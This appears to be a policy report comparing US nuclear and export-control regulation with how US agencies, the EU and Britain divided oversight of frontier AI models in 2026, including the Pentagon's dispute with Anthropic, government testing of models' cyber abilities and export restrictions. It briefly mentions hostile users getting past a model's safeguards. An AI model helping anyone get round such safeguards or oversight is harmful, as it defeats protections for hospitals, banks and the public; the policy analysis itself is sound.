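By 1973 even the AEC's director of regulation, L. Manning Muntzing, was telling Congress it was time for a separate regulator. The energy crisis gave politicians another reason to reorganise. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a file of papers prepared for President Gerald Ford, lists among the bill's purposes bringing scattered energy research together and separating nuclear safety from promotion. The Defense Department did not object to the bill, which left the weapons programme without an outside safety regulator.

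Ford signed the bill on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975, as Wellock and Boyle record in *Atomic Fission* (2025). The Energy Research and Development Administration took over weapons, research and the job of promoting nuclear power, and became part of the new Energy Department in 1977. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing of commercial reactors and control of civilian nuclear materials. The NRC started with about 1,900 employees, a fifth of the two agencies' combined staff, but only $140 million, 3 per cent of their combined funding.

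The NRC also received its own office for safety research, a sensible precaution because the AEC had diverted money from safety research on existing reactors to develop new ones. But after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power remained in key NRC offices despite the split.

Whether a reactor needs an NRC licence depends on who runs it and why. The Energy Department approves its own research reactors, and together with the navy it oversees the reactors in warships. The president can also let the Defense Department build or operate reactors for military purposes without an NRC licence. Some reactors on military sites still fall under the NRC. An armed forces medical research institute runs a reactor under an NRC licence, and the NRC is due to license a small reactor at Eielson Air Force Base in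 Alaska. But a research reactor at the White Sands missile range has an army permit, and the Energy Department is reviewing a mobile reactor for the armed forces.

The boundary between civilian and military authority is becoming harder to draw. The army's Janus programme, announced in October 2025, will use army permits, but its reactors may also supply the public grid. Ponangi and Lutz point out that military reactors selling surplus power would raise new questions for both the NRC and the Defense Department. People living near such a reactor would face the same danger whoever bought the electricity.

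### Advice without power at the weapons sites

The people running the wartime bomb programme set their own nuclear safety rules, and their successors continued to do so for four decades. Accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl made Congress doubt that the Energy Department could police itself. By 1989 all the main plants making weapons material had shut down for safety reasons.

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has five seats and about 110 staff to watch roughly 100 facilities. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains that the board publishes recommendations but can't make rules or impose penalties. The energy secretary must answer the recommendations in writing, and the board reports unresolved safety problems to Congress every year. The law also entitles the board to prompt access to sites, staff and documents.

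The arrangement worked fairly well for a long time. According to the Library of Congress, energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation the board made in its first two decades. That record could partly reflect caution, since a board that can't give orders may avoid recommending anything a secretary would refuse.

In December 1996 an Energy Department working group recommended that the NRC regulate nuclear safety at the department's sites, according to *Successful Transition of DOE*. The two agencies ran a trial but disagreed about the costs and benefits of outside regulation, as GAO's *Department of Energy* (1999) reports. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998) opposed outside regulation of the weapons programme because delays could harm national security. The board had an interest in opposing it, since an outside regulator might have replaced the board. But its worry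 was reasonable, because work on the nuclear deterrent could not stop for two years while a licence was pending.

By August 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) had two members left, one short of the three it needed to vote. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that one of them left in October when his term ended. Congress had added to the problem with a 2020 defence law that stopped most members from staying on until a successor arrived. The Spokesman-Review warned that after a year without enough members, the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations and could offer only nonbinding advice.

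The board's remaining member, Patricia Lee, wrote to Congress in July 2026 that the board was having the worst access problems in its history (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). Her letter lists eight refusals by the Energy Department in six months, including a refusal to let the board's staff rejoin a regular safety call between the weapons sites. Without access, the board could not review electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current at the Pantex plant in Texas. The energy secretary had not answered the board's April letter of complaint.

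For decades, the law had required secretaries to cooperate with the board, and it was still in force. But the board couldn't penalise a secretary who didn't cooperate, and the president could weaken the board by leaving seats empty. An AI testing body that could only advise the Defense Department would have the same weaknesses.

### Did the NRC block new reactors?

Critics say that the NRC, once it no longer had to promote nuclear power, regulated it almost out of existence, and some evidence supports them. The first reactor at the Beaver Valley plant received its operating licence in 1976, six years after its construction permit. The second received its permit in 1974 and waited 13 years for its licence. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980, and it tightened its requirements while companies were still building reactors. It also issued eight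 times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin found that inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) often demanded more than the rules required. Of the plant employees it surveyed, 41 per cent reported retribution for not going along with the NRC's requests. Utilities had commissioned the study, but a year later the NRC's own inspector general found that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on the most important safety issues.

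The timing counts against the stronger charge that the NRC killed the industry. Utilities had placed no new orders since 1978, the year before the accident, and construction costs had been rising steeply for years. Licensing delays also began before the NRC existed. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 in 1970, because the AEC's caseload had grown sixfold while its staff had grown by only 50%. In 1971 a court ruled that the AEC had to study the environmental effects of its licences properly, which added about two years to pending decisions.

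In the 2000s Congress raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds to prepare for an expected wave of applications. By 2025 the NRC had issued 14 combined licences, which allow a company to build and then operate a reactor. But licences alone evidently weren't enough to bring about a nuclear revival.

Others have accused the NRC of being too lenient. The presidential commission of 1979 thought it cared more about licensing than safety, and in 1997 Congress's auditors faulted it for tolerating declining performance at some plants. It seems likely that the NRC made plants already under construction slower and more expensive to finish, but that other costs did more to end new orders. The order numbers can't rule out that the NRC also deterred some orders, because a utility that expected years of delay might never have applied.

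Congress and presidents have recently pushed the NRC to move faster. A 2019 law required it to write licensing rules suitable for any type of reactor, and the ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to add the benefits of nuclear energy to its mission statement. The second change was a small step back towards combining safety regulation with promotion of nuclear energy, which Congress had ended in 1974. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to review all its rules, and by July 2026 it was working on more than 25 rule changes.

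The same order requires the NRC to speed up its review of any reactor design that the Energy or Defense Department has already tested, and to look only at risks that the department didn't address. A companion order directed the Energy Department to approve at least three test reactors by 4 July 2026, and another directed the Defense Department to have a reactor running on a base by 2028. An October 2025 agreement lets NRC staff observe the Energy Department's safety reviews and use the findings.

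Reusing good test results saves time, but a department under orders to approve reactors quickly would settle part of the safety case before the independent regulator, the NRC, saw the design. The NRC can protect itself if its staff attend the department's reviews and are allowed to reopen any question they consider badly answered. Longstreth and colleagues, whose organisation promotes new energy technology, see signs that recent reforms are working but advise against sweeping change. They fear it could damage public confidence in nuclear power and slow the NRC while everyone learns new procedures.

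### How an export licence moves through the departments

Exporters of some dual-use goods, such as certain sensors and lasers, need a licence from the Commerce Department. The security departments often want to refuse, and exporters want a quick answer. President Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12981 of 5 December 1995, printed in the Federal Register's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), set out how to settle such disagreements. The table shows every stage of a disputed application under the order as Clinton signed it.

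| What happens | Who acts | Days allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the application and refer it | Commerce | 9 | 9 |
| Recommend approval or denial | Defense, State, Energy and the arms control agency | 30 | 39 |
| Decide a case on which they disagree | Chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal | Any department that disagrees | 5 | 58 |
| Vote | Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
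| Appeal | Any department that disagrees | 5 | 74 |
| Vote | Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the president | Head of a department that disagrees | 5 | 90 |

The stages add up to 90 days, the order's limit for settling an application or sending it to the president. The reviewing departments get the longest stage, and they may tell Commerce that they don't need to see certain routine applications. A department that wants to deny a licence must give reasons and cite the law and regulation that support them. If it fails to reply properly within 30 days, the order treats it as having no objection.

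Commerce has an advantage at the first stage because its secretary appoints the chair of the Operating Committee, who decides without a vote. The two higher bodies decide by majority. Five agencies had votes in 1995, so the Defense Department needed two allies to win. Representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA took part without voting, so they could contribute secret information but not block a sale.

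A Senate-confirmed official must sign a department's first appeal, and the head of the department must sign the next two. This discourages departments from appealing over every machine tool. It may also discourage a junior expert with a good objection, if the department's head has no time to study the case.

A decision can take longer than the 90-day limit because the clock stops while an applicant supplies information, officials check a foreign buyer, or another government gives assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. The president has no deadline. Companies can't enforce any of the time limits in court, because the order creates no right to sue.

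The procedure also had a weak legal basis. The main export law had expired in 1994, so Clinton relied on emergency powers. Congress revived the law in November 2000, but it lapsed again the following August, as *Principal Statutory Authority for the Export Administration Regulations* (2001) explains. A later president could rewrite the procedure without asking Congress.

### Encryption moves to Commerce

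Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Armies and spies had been its main users, but by the 1990s banks, software companies and online shops needed it too. US export rules still listed strong encryption with weapons on the munitions list, which the State Department administers.

In November 1996 Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list and left products designed specifically for military use on the munitions list. The change reflected the shift to mostly civilian buyers. The security agencies kept much of their influence, because Defense could still review licence applications and the Justice Department gained a role. The government also let companies export some stronger products only if they promised to develop systems from which officials could recover the keys.

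Civilian authorities therefore gained jurisdiction only after civilian use had become large, and the security departments still took part in decisions. Dividing jurisdiction by purpose was workable because a military encryption device was often a different product from the software in an office computer. The dispute was also only about exports, since Americans could already use strong encryption within the United States.

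### Why frontier AI is harder to divide

A submarine's reactor is a separate machine from the one that powers a city, so Congress could exempt the navy without exempting electricity companies. But the company behind the flaw-finder could sell the same model to a hospital and an air force. If the law exempted every model that the armed forces used, a developer could escape oversight by winning a defence contract. Exempting only the military use, as the European Union's AI Act does, would be better because the civilian regulator would stay in charge of the model. The armed forces could still receive the model early under their own rules while the public release waited for approval.

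The Defense Department would be judging a product it also wants to buy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directing the national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A department eager to have a model may overlook its faults, much as the AEC did with reactors. It may also want to keep the model from everyone else. The department needs a say because of what it knows, but its mixed motives are a good reason not to give it a veto.

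Secrecy is the hardest problem. The NRC publishes its safety evaluations and holds hearings, so outsiders can check its reasoning, but an AI regulator couldn't publish a test report that explained how the flaw-finder breaks into hospitals. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a testing body that handles secrets badly could turn into a branch of the intelligence agencies, while one that avoids them could leave a dangerous ability unexamined until an adversary finds it.

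The AEC had no good security reason to hide its cooling tests, but an AI agency would have one for hiding almost every alarming result. Outsiders therefore couldn't easily tell whether the agency was protecting the country, a developer or itself. Under the June 2026 executive order, the NSA already leads the classified tests of models' cyber abilities. A law could require the testers to give every result to a civilian inspector and a congressional committee, both with security clearances. The safety board's troubles suggest that the law should also penalize refusals of access, for example by suspending approval until the inspector has seen the file.

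Export officials can also investigate a named buyer before they approve a sale. A developer that releases a model to the public may have millions of customers and can't check each of them this way, so reviewers would have to judge the model and its safeguards instead.

If Congress adapted the 1995 procedure to the release of frontier models, the health department would need a vote, since no member of the export committees represents hospitals. Commerce would send out the flaw-finder's test results by day 9, and Defense would have until day 39 to ask for a delay and give its reasons. If Defense lost at every stage, its secretary could still appeal to the president on day 90. That is three times the 30-day early look that the June order asks companies to give the government. Hospitals would remain exposed during the dispute unless they could use the model in the meantime.

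The rule that treats a late reply as consent would also need to change. It makes sense for an ordinary machine tool, but it would be risky for a model that only the NSA's experts can test properly. After a missed deadline, cases involving the most dangerous models could go straight to the White House, and the president would have to decide by a set date.

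## How US ministries shared frontier AI oversight in 2026

In 2026 no federal statute gave any US agency power over frontier models as such, so departments used the powers they already had. The Pentagon controlled military purchases. The Commerce Department had export rules and voluntary testing agreements, and the intelligence agencies knew of software flaws unknown to civilian testers. All of them answered to one president, which should have made it easier to coordinate.

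### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop its limits on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

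On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to remove two limits on the use of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare the company a risk to the military supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused to remove either limit, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

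Civilian agencies complied within days of the president's post ordering them to stop using Claude. The Treasury, the health department and several Commerce Department offices cut it off, as did the State Department, whose staff wrote that they were acting "per POTUS", meaning on the president's orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission also removed it from its systems. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. The president's post spread a bad decision to housing finance and veterans' health care, even though dividing oversight among agencies is supposed to confine such a decision to one field.

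The supply-chain law requires the defense secretary to consult procurement officials, explain in writing why milder steps wouldn't work, and notify committees of Congress before excluding a supplier. The Pentagon's own rules also require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence. The Pentagon later conceded that it had made procedural errors. It based its case on a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions, which warned that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a war. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not rebut this.

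Apart from the notice to Congress, all of that consultation happens inside the Pentagon. Hegseth had no duty to ask Commerce, whose testers had worked with Anthropic under an agreement since 2024 and could have given a second opinion on the models. That opinion might not have changed the outcome, because the memo's complaints covered Anthropic's public statements as well as its software, but it would have been on file when a judge asked for the evidence.

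The ban soon became awkward. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to it. News reports that month said the NSA and NASA had begun using it. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services about seven weeks earlier, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was still defending the blacklisting in court. By early May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

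The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the president's ban and one designation. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington left the other designation in force for the time being, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic could therefore work with civilian agencies but not the Pentagon. Military contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk.

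On 27 August, six months after the ban, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a hearing. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. An appeal was expected (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), and the case in Washington was still open.

Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, told Axios in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that regulating by contract gives great power to the agency that negotiates the contract, because the terms become the administration's policy. The Pentagon had good reason to care about a supplier's limits on weapons, but it had no special knowledge of whether the health department should use Claude.

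### Commerce and the intelligence agencies compete to test models

The Commerce Department's testing office began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. No statute establishes the office (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*), so a commerce secretary could close it.

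On 5 May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Together, the agreements gave it voluntary access to five developers' models before release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none so that testers could measure a model's full abilities.

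The agreements also allowed evaluators from across the government to take part in the tests, some of which could use classified facilities. A group of experts from several agencies gave regular feedback. As the companies' main point of contact, CAISI was close to a lead body, but it depended on the goodwill of the companies and the other departments.

That goodwill ran out within days, when White House officials had CAISI take down the announcement. The National Cyber Director's office had proposed an evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, and the Commerce Department was resisting the proposal. One person described the dispute as a "knife fight" to Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*).

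The intelligence agencies had a good claim to take part. The NSA was already testing Mythos, and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the agency early access to such tools. But he also wanted a role for Commerce, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Commerce officials warned that companies would stop volunteering their models if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) adds that the NSA doesn't specialise in biology or chemistry, fields in which a model might help someone make a weapon.

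These arguments support joint testing, which CAISI's agreements already allowed. They did not settle who would decide how to respond to an alarming result, which may have been the departments' real dispute.

Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, raised concerns. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other partners, but some in the industry wanted 14. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found little else changed, except that the commerce secretary was formally added to the officials to be consulted.

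### What the June order assigned to each agency

Executive Order 14409 spread oversight of frontier AI across much of the government. The table is based on the order's text. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the part of Homeland Security that defends civilian networks.

| Task | Lead | Agencies or officials to consult or coordinate with | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
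| Defend national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | None named | 2 July |
| Defend the military's own systems | Defense | None named | 2 July |
| Issue directives to defend civilian federal systems, and help hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | White House budget office, national security adviser, National Cyber Director | 2 July |
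| Form a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | 2 July |
| Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws | White House budget office | National Cyber Director, CISA | 2 July |
| Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | None named | 1 August |
| Build classified tests of models' cyber abilities | Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser, Commerce (through NIST) | 1 August |
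| Determine which models are "covered frontier models" | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser, CISA, others in Defense | 1 August for the threshold |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser, Commerce (through NIST) | 1 August |
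| Prosecute hacking that uses AI | Attorney General | None named | No date |

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to require a licence or any other approval before release.

The order doesn't name a chair for the three departments that share the two design jobs. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA first for the tests and the Treasury first for the framework, but that division isn't in the order. Commerce has a say in how the tests work but isn't named among the agencies the NSA must consult on which models are covered. The health department has no named role, though rural hospitals are among the intended users of the defensive tools. Unlike the 1995 export procedure,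 the order sets no deadline for consulted agencies to reply and provides no way to escalate disputes.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the framework could miss dangerous models if developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Funding was another weakness, because the order relied on existing budgets and the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run the clearinghouse in 2027.

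A week after the signing, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing internally. Some officials complained that the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group. OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more money and responsibility.

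In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He noted that CAISI's earlier reports had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. Details of a dangerous ability may have to stay secret, but halting all reports also withheld findings like those about DeepSeek.

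### Eighteen days without two models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order ruling out mandatory licences, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a limited group of users. The department's directive required Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality.

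Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The government feared that hostile users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to Politico reporting cited in Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

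Outsiders can't judge who was right because the evidence is not public. A short suspension was reasonable if the weakness gave attackers abilities they could not get from any rival model. But if other models had similar weaknesses, suspending two products from one company protected very few people.

Export law was also poorly suited to the job. The directive did not apply to American criminals, so it protected hospitals and banks from them only because Anthropic shut the models down completely. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to find and fix flaws. In the last full week of June, the government allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use it again.

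Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. Anthropic also said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Early access was still voluntary under the June order, but Anthropic now had a strong reason to grant it.

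The government treated OpenAI differently. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delayed the public launch at the government's request, apparently without an export directive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not think this was the best process.

### Testing in private

A White House official said that the voluntary framework was finished by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A month later, the White House still had not published it (Curi, 2026, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*). Curi also describes Commerce and the White House science office competing for influence over AI policy, an account that a White House spokesperson dismissed as "fake news".

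In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the tests (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). By October, officials had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Curi reported that the Commerce Department was managing the reviews. The June order had given Commerce only a consulting role in the framework's design, but it made sense for Commerce to run the reviews because it already had testers and agreements with the companies. However, the framework was unpublished, so a company's customers couldn't tell which agency would decide what, or by when.

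The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It also recommends that NIST, CAISI's parent body, publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The research centres could catch technical errors, but they work for the Defense Department, so they would be a weaker check on that department's motives.

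CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and had given up shares in the company to take the job, but White House officials were reportedly worried about the connection. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic thus contributed to the removal of a civilian testing office's director. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Raman, who heads NIST, became acting director and was still doing both jobs in November.

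CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million a year. The Pentagon's two-year agreement with Anthropic alone had been worth up to $200 million, ten times CAISI's budget over two years.

Control of CAISI was also moving towards the White House. Around April, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Cairncross and Kratsios because of coordination problems with Commerce, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the arrangement as informal. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to suit the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring CAISI more money. Both could happen, and an informal arrangement also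 makes it hard for Congress to find out who told the testers what to do.

### The task force and the accord

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. They agreed to outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on their models. The accord appears to have no legal force, and nothing published by early October assigned any agency to enforce it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would check that the companies kept their promises.

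Trump then set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. In May, security officials had wanted to put model testing under that office. Clayton now became responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government, while Commerce still managed the reviews. His three deputies on the task force included Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Ferguson's appointment gave at least one civilian enforcement agency a senior role.

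*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started the 120-day period for its report. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The task force asked the president's outside science advisers to assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. These areas are broader than the June order's tests, which cover only cyber abilities.

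The charter treats the industry as the main manager of AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. It also lets the task force continue past its deadline or hand its functions to a government agency. One question for the report is whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan, whose own bill would require developers to report serious incidents, criticised the task force for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

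If the developer of the flaw-finder finished its model now, it could let the government examine it for 30 days, and Commerce would probably manage the review with help from the NSA. Hospitals might get early access, but they could not look up the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. If the review went badly, the framework would give officials no power to stop the developer from releasing the model. Commerce could bar foreign nationals from using it and hope that the developer would shut it down for everyone, as Anthropic did. After the criminal gang's break-in, the accord would not clearly require the developer to tell any federal agency how the gang got past its safeguards.

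### What the divided system achieved and what it cost

Officials could act quickly because they used existing powers. Commerce didn't have to wait for Congress before it restricted Fable 5, and three departments produced a testing framework in 60 days. But the quickest decisions did not last. A judge suspended the president's ban on Anthropic after 27 days, and Commerce lifted its export restrictions after 18 days. The framework lasted longer, partly because it imposed no requirements.

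The government also heard concerns from several sources. CAISI tested for biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking, while the NSA could compare the flaws a model found with those the agency had kept secret. In June another company's warning about Fable 5 reached officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations. This helped, because people who have tested a model may be slow to admit that they missed something. Once the ban weakened, agencies could also make their own choices, so the NSA and NASA could use Mythos for defence while the Pentagon was still in court.

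The same freedom produced contradictory signals. Between February and July, Anthropic was a banned supplier, a testing partner, a source of tools for the NSA, the target of an export directive and then a collaborator again. More than 100 business customers asked the company what the Pentagon's actions meant for them. Because of the dispute, which was about weapons and surveillance, one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model to carry out a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

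Companies had few ways to contest a decision before it hurt them. The Pentagon's letter gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal, but the designation took effect immediately. Anthropic got the export restrictions lifted by negotiating with the department that had imposed them. The June order provides no appeal against an NSA decision that a model is covered, and it creates no right to sue. That matters less while the framework is voluntary, but after the events of June, developers may not feel free to opt out.

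The government had little expertise where it most needed it, and rivalry between departments made this worse. CAISI had working relationships with all five developers, but officials spent the spring arguing over whether to build a second centre and the summer setting up a process that partly duplicated CAISI's work.

The departments could act together when the president gave them a clear instruction. Agencies removed Claude within days of the ban, and the August framework was ready by its deadline. Technical staff from different agencies could also work together under CAISI's agreements. But agency leaders failed to agree on who should have the final say, and no law settled the question.

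### One regulator under the same president

A single specialist regulator with a clear statute would have prevented much of the contest between Commerce and the intelligence agencies. In June it could have compared Fable 5 with its rivals and limited the model's risky functions for all users, instead of restricting access by nationality. The NSA would still have held secret information that the regulator needed, so the two would have had to cooperate.

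The Pentagon's blacklisting could have happened even with a specialist AI regulator, because the armed forces would still buy AI under their own procurement laws and the regulator would probably have had no power over whom they refused to buy from. Commerce could still have issued the June directive unless Congress had also limited the use of export controls.

A specialist AI regulator would still have faced pressure from the president. The NRC and the SEC are independent commissions, but both followed the ban on Anthropic within about a week. This suggests that formal independence would not have kept an AI regulator out of the quarrel. It doesn't show that either commission would change its regulatory decisions under pressure, because giving up one supplier's software is much easier than changing a decision about a reactor. The president could also have tried to force out the AI regulator's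 head, as the White House did with Burns.

Some of the year's other failures had little to do with the number of agencies. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blames weakened agencies, conflicting impulses about regulation and the influence of outside interests. A single regulator could have suffered from all three. Congress could have given it $10 million a year, and White House officials could have told it to stop publishing. Weakening it would also have done more damage, because no other agency would have been testing models. In 2026 the NSA could keep testing Mythos while CAISI went through three leaders.

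Congress could have prevented some of these failures with either one regulator or several ministries. It could have required whoever restricted a model to give the developer written reasons within a few days and to publish a redacted version. In June, that would have shown Anthropic what it had to fix and given other developers a reason to check their own models.

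## Separating models from their uses in the European Union and Britain

The European Union has one office for general-purpose models and many national authorities for the products built on them. Britain leaves uses of AI to its existing regulators, and has an institute that tests models but can't give orders to the companies that make them.

### Who supervises what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. It applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. National authorities in the 27 member states supervise most AI systems, the products and services that use the models. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it is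 less independent than the commissions that many American supporters of a single regulator want.

A simple division between models and products doesn't work well when one company makes both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Act originally had the AI Office supervise such products as well, to avoid overlapping powers (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024). In July 2026 the EU changed the division through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), a set of amendments known as the digital omnibus. The table shows the new division.

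| What needs supervision | Who supervises it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the company that made the model, or from the same corporate group | AI Office |
| A product that another company builds on the model | National authority |
| A medical device, whoever made the model | National authority |
| AI built into a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
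| AI that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |
| AI for exclusively military or national security purposes | Nobody |

The amendments made the AI Office the only supervisor of the systems assigned to it, and added corporate groups and very large platforms to its remit. They left several kinds of system, including those for critical infrastructure, courts and some financial services, with national authorities even when one company makes both the model and the product. The European Commission says centralising supervision was meant to reduce fragmentation for developers. The Commission already supervised platforms under another law, the Digital Services Act. In January 2026 it used that law to investigate the social network X over sexual images made with its AI tool Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*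 (2026). iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reports that the Commission has also said ChatGPT should count as a very large search engine.

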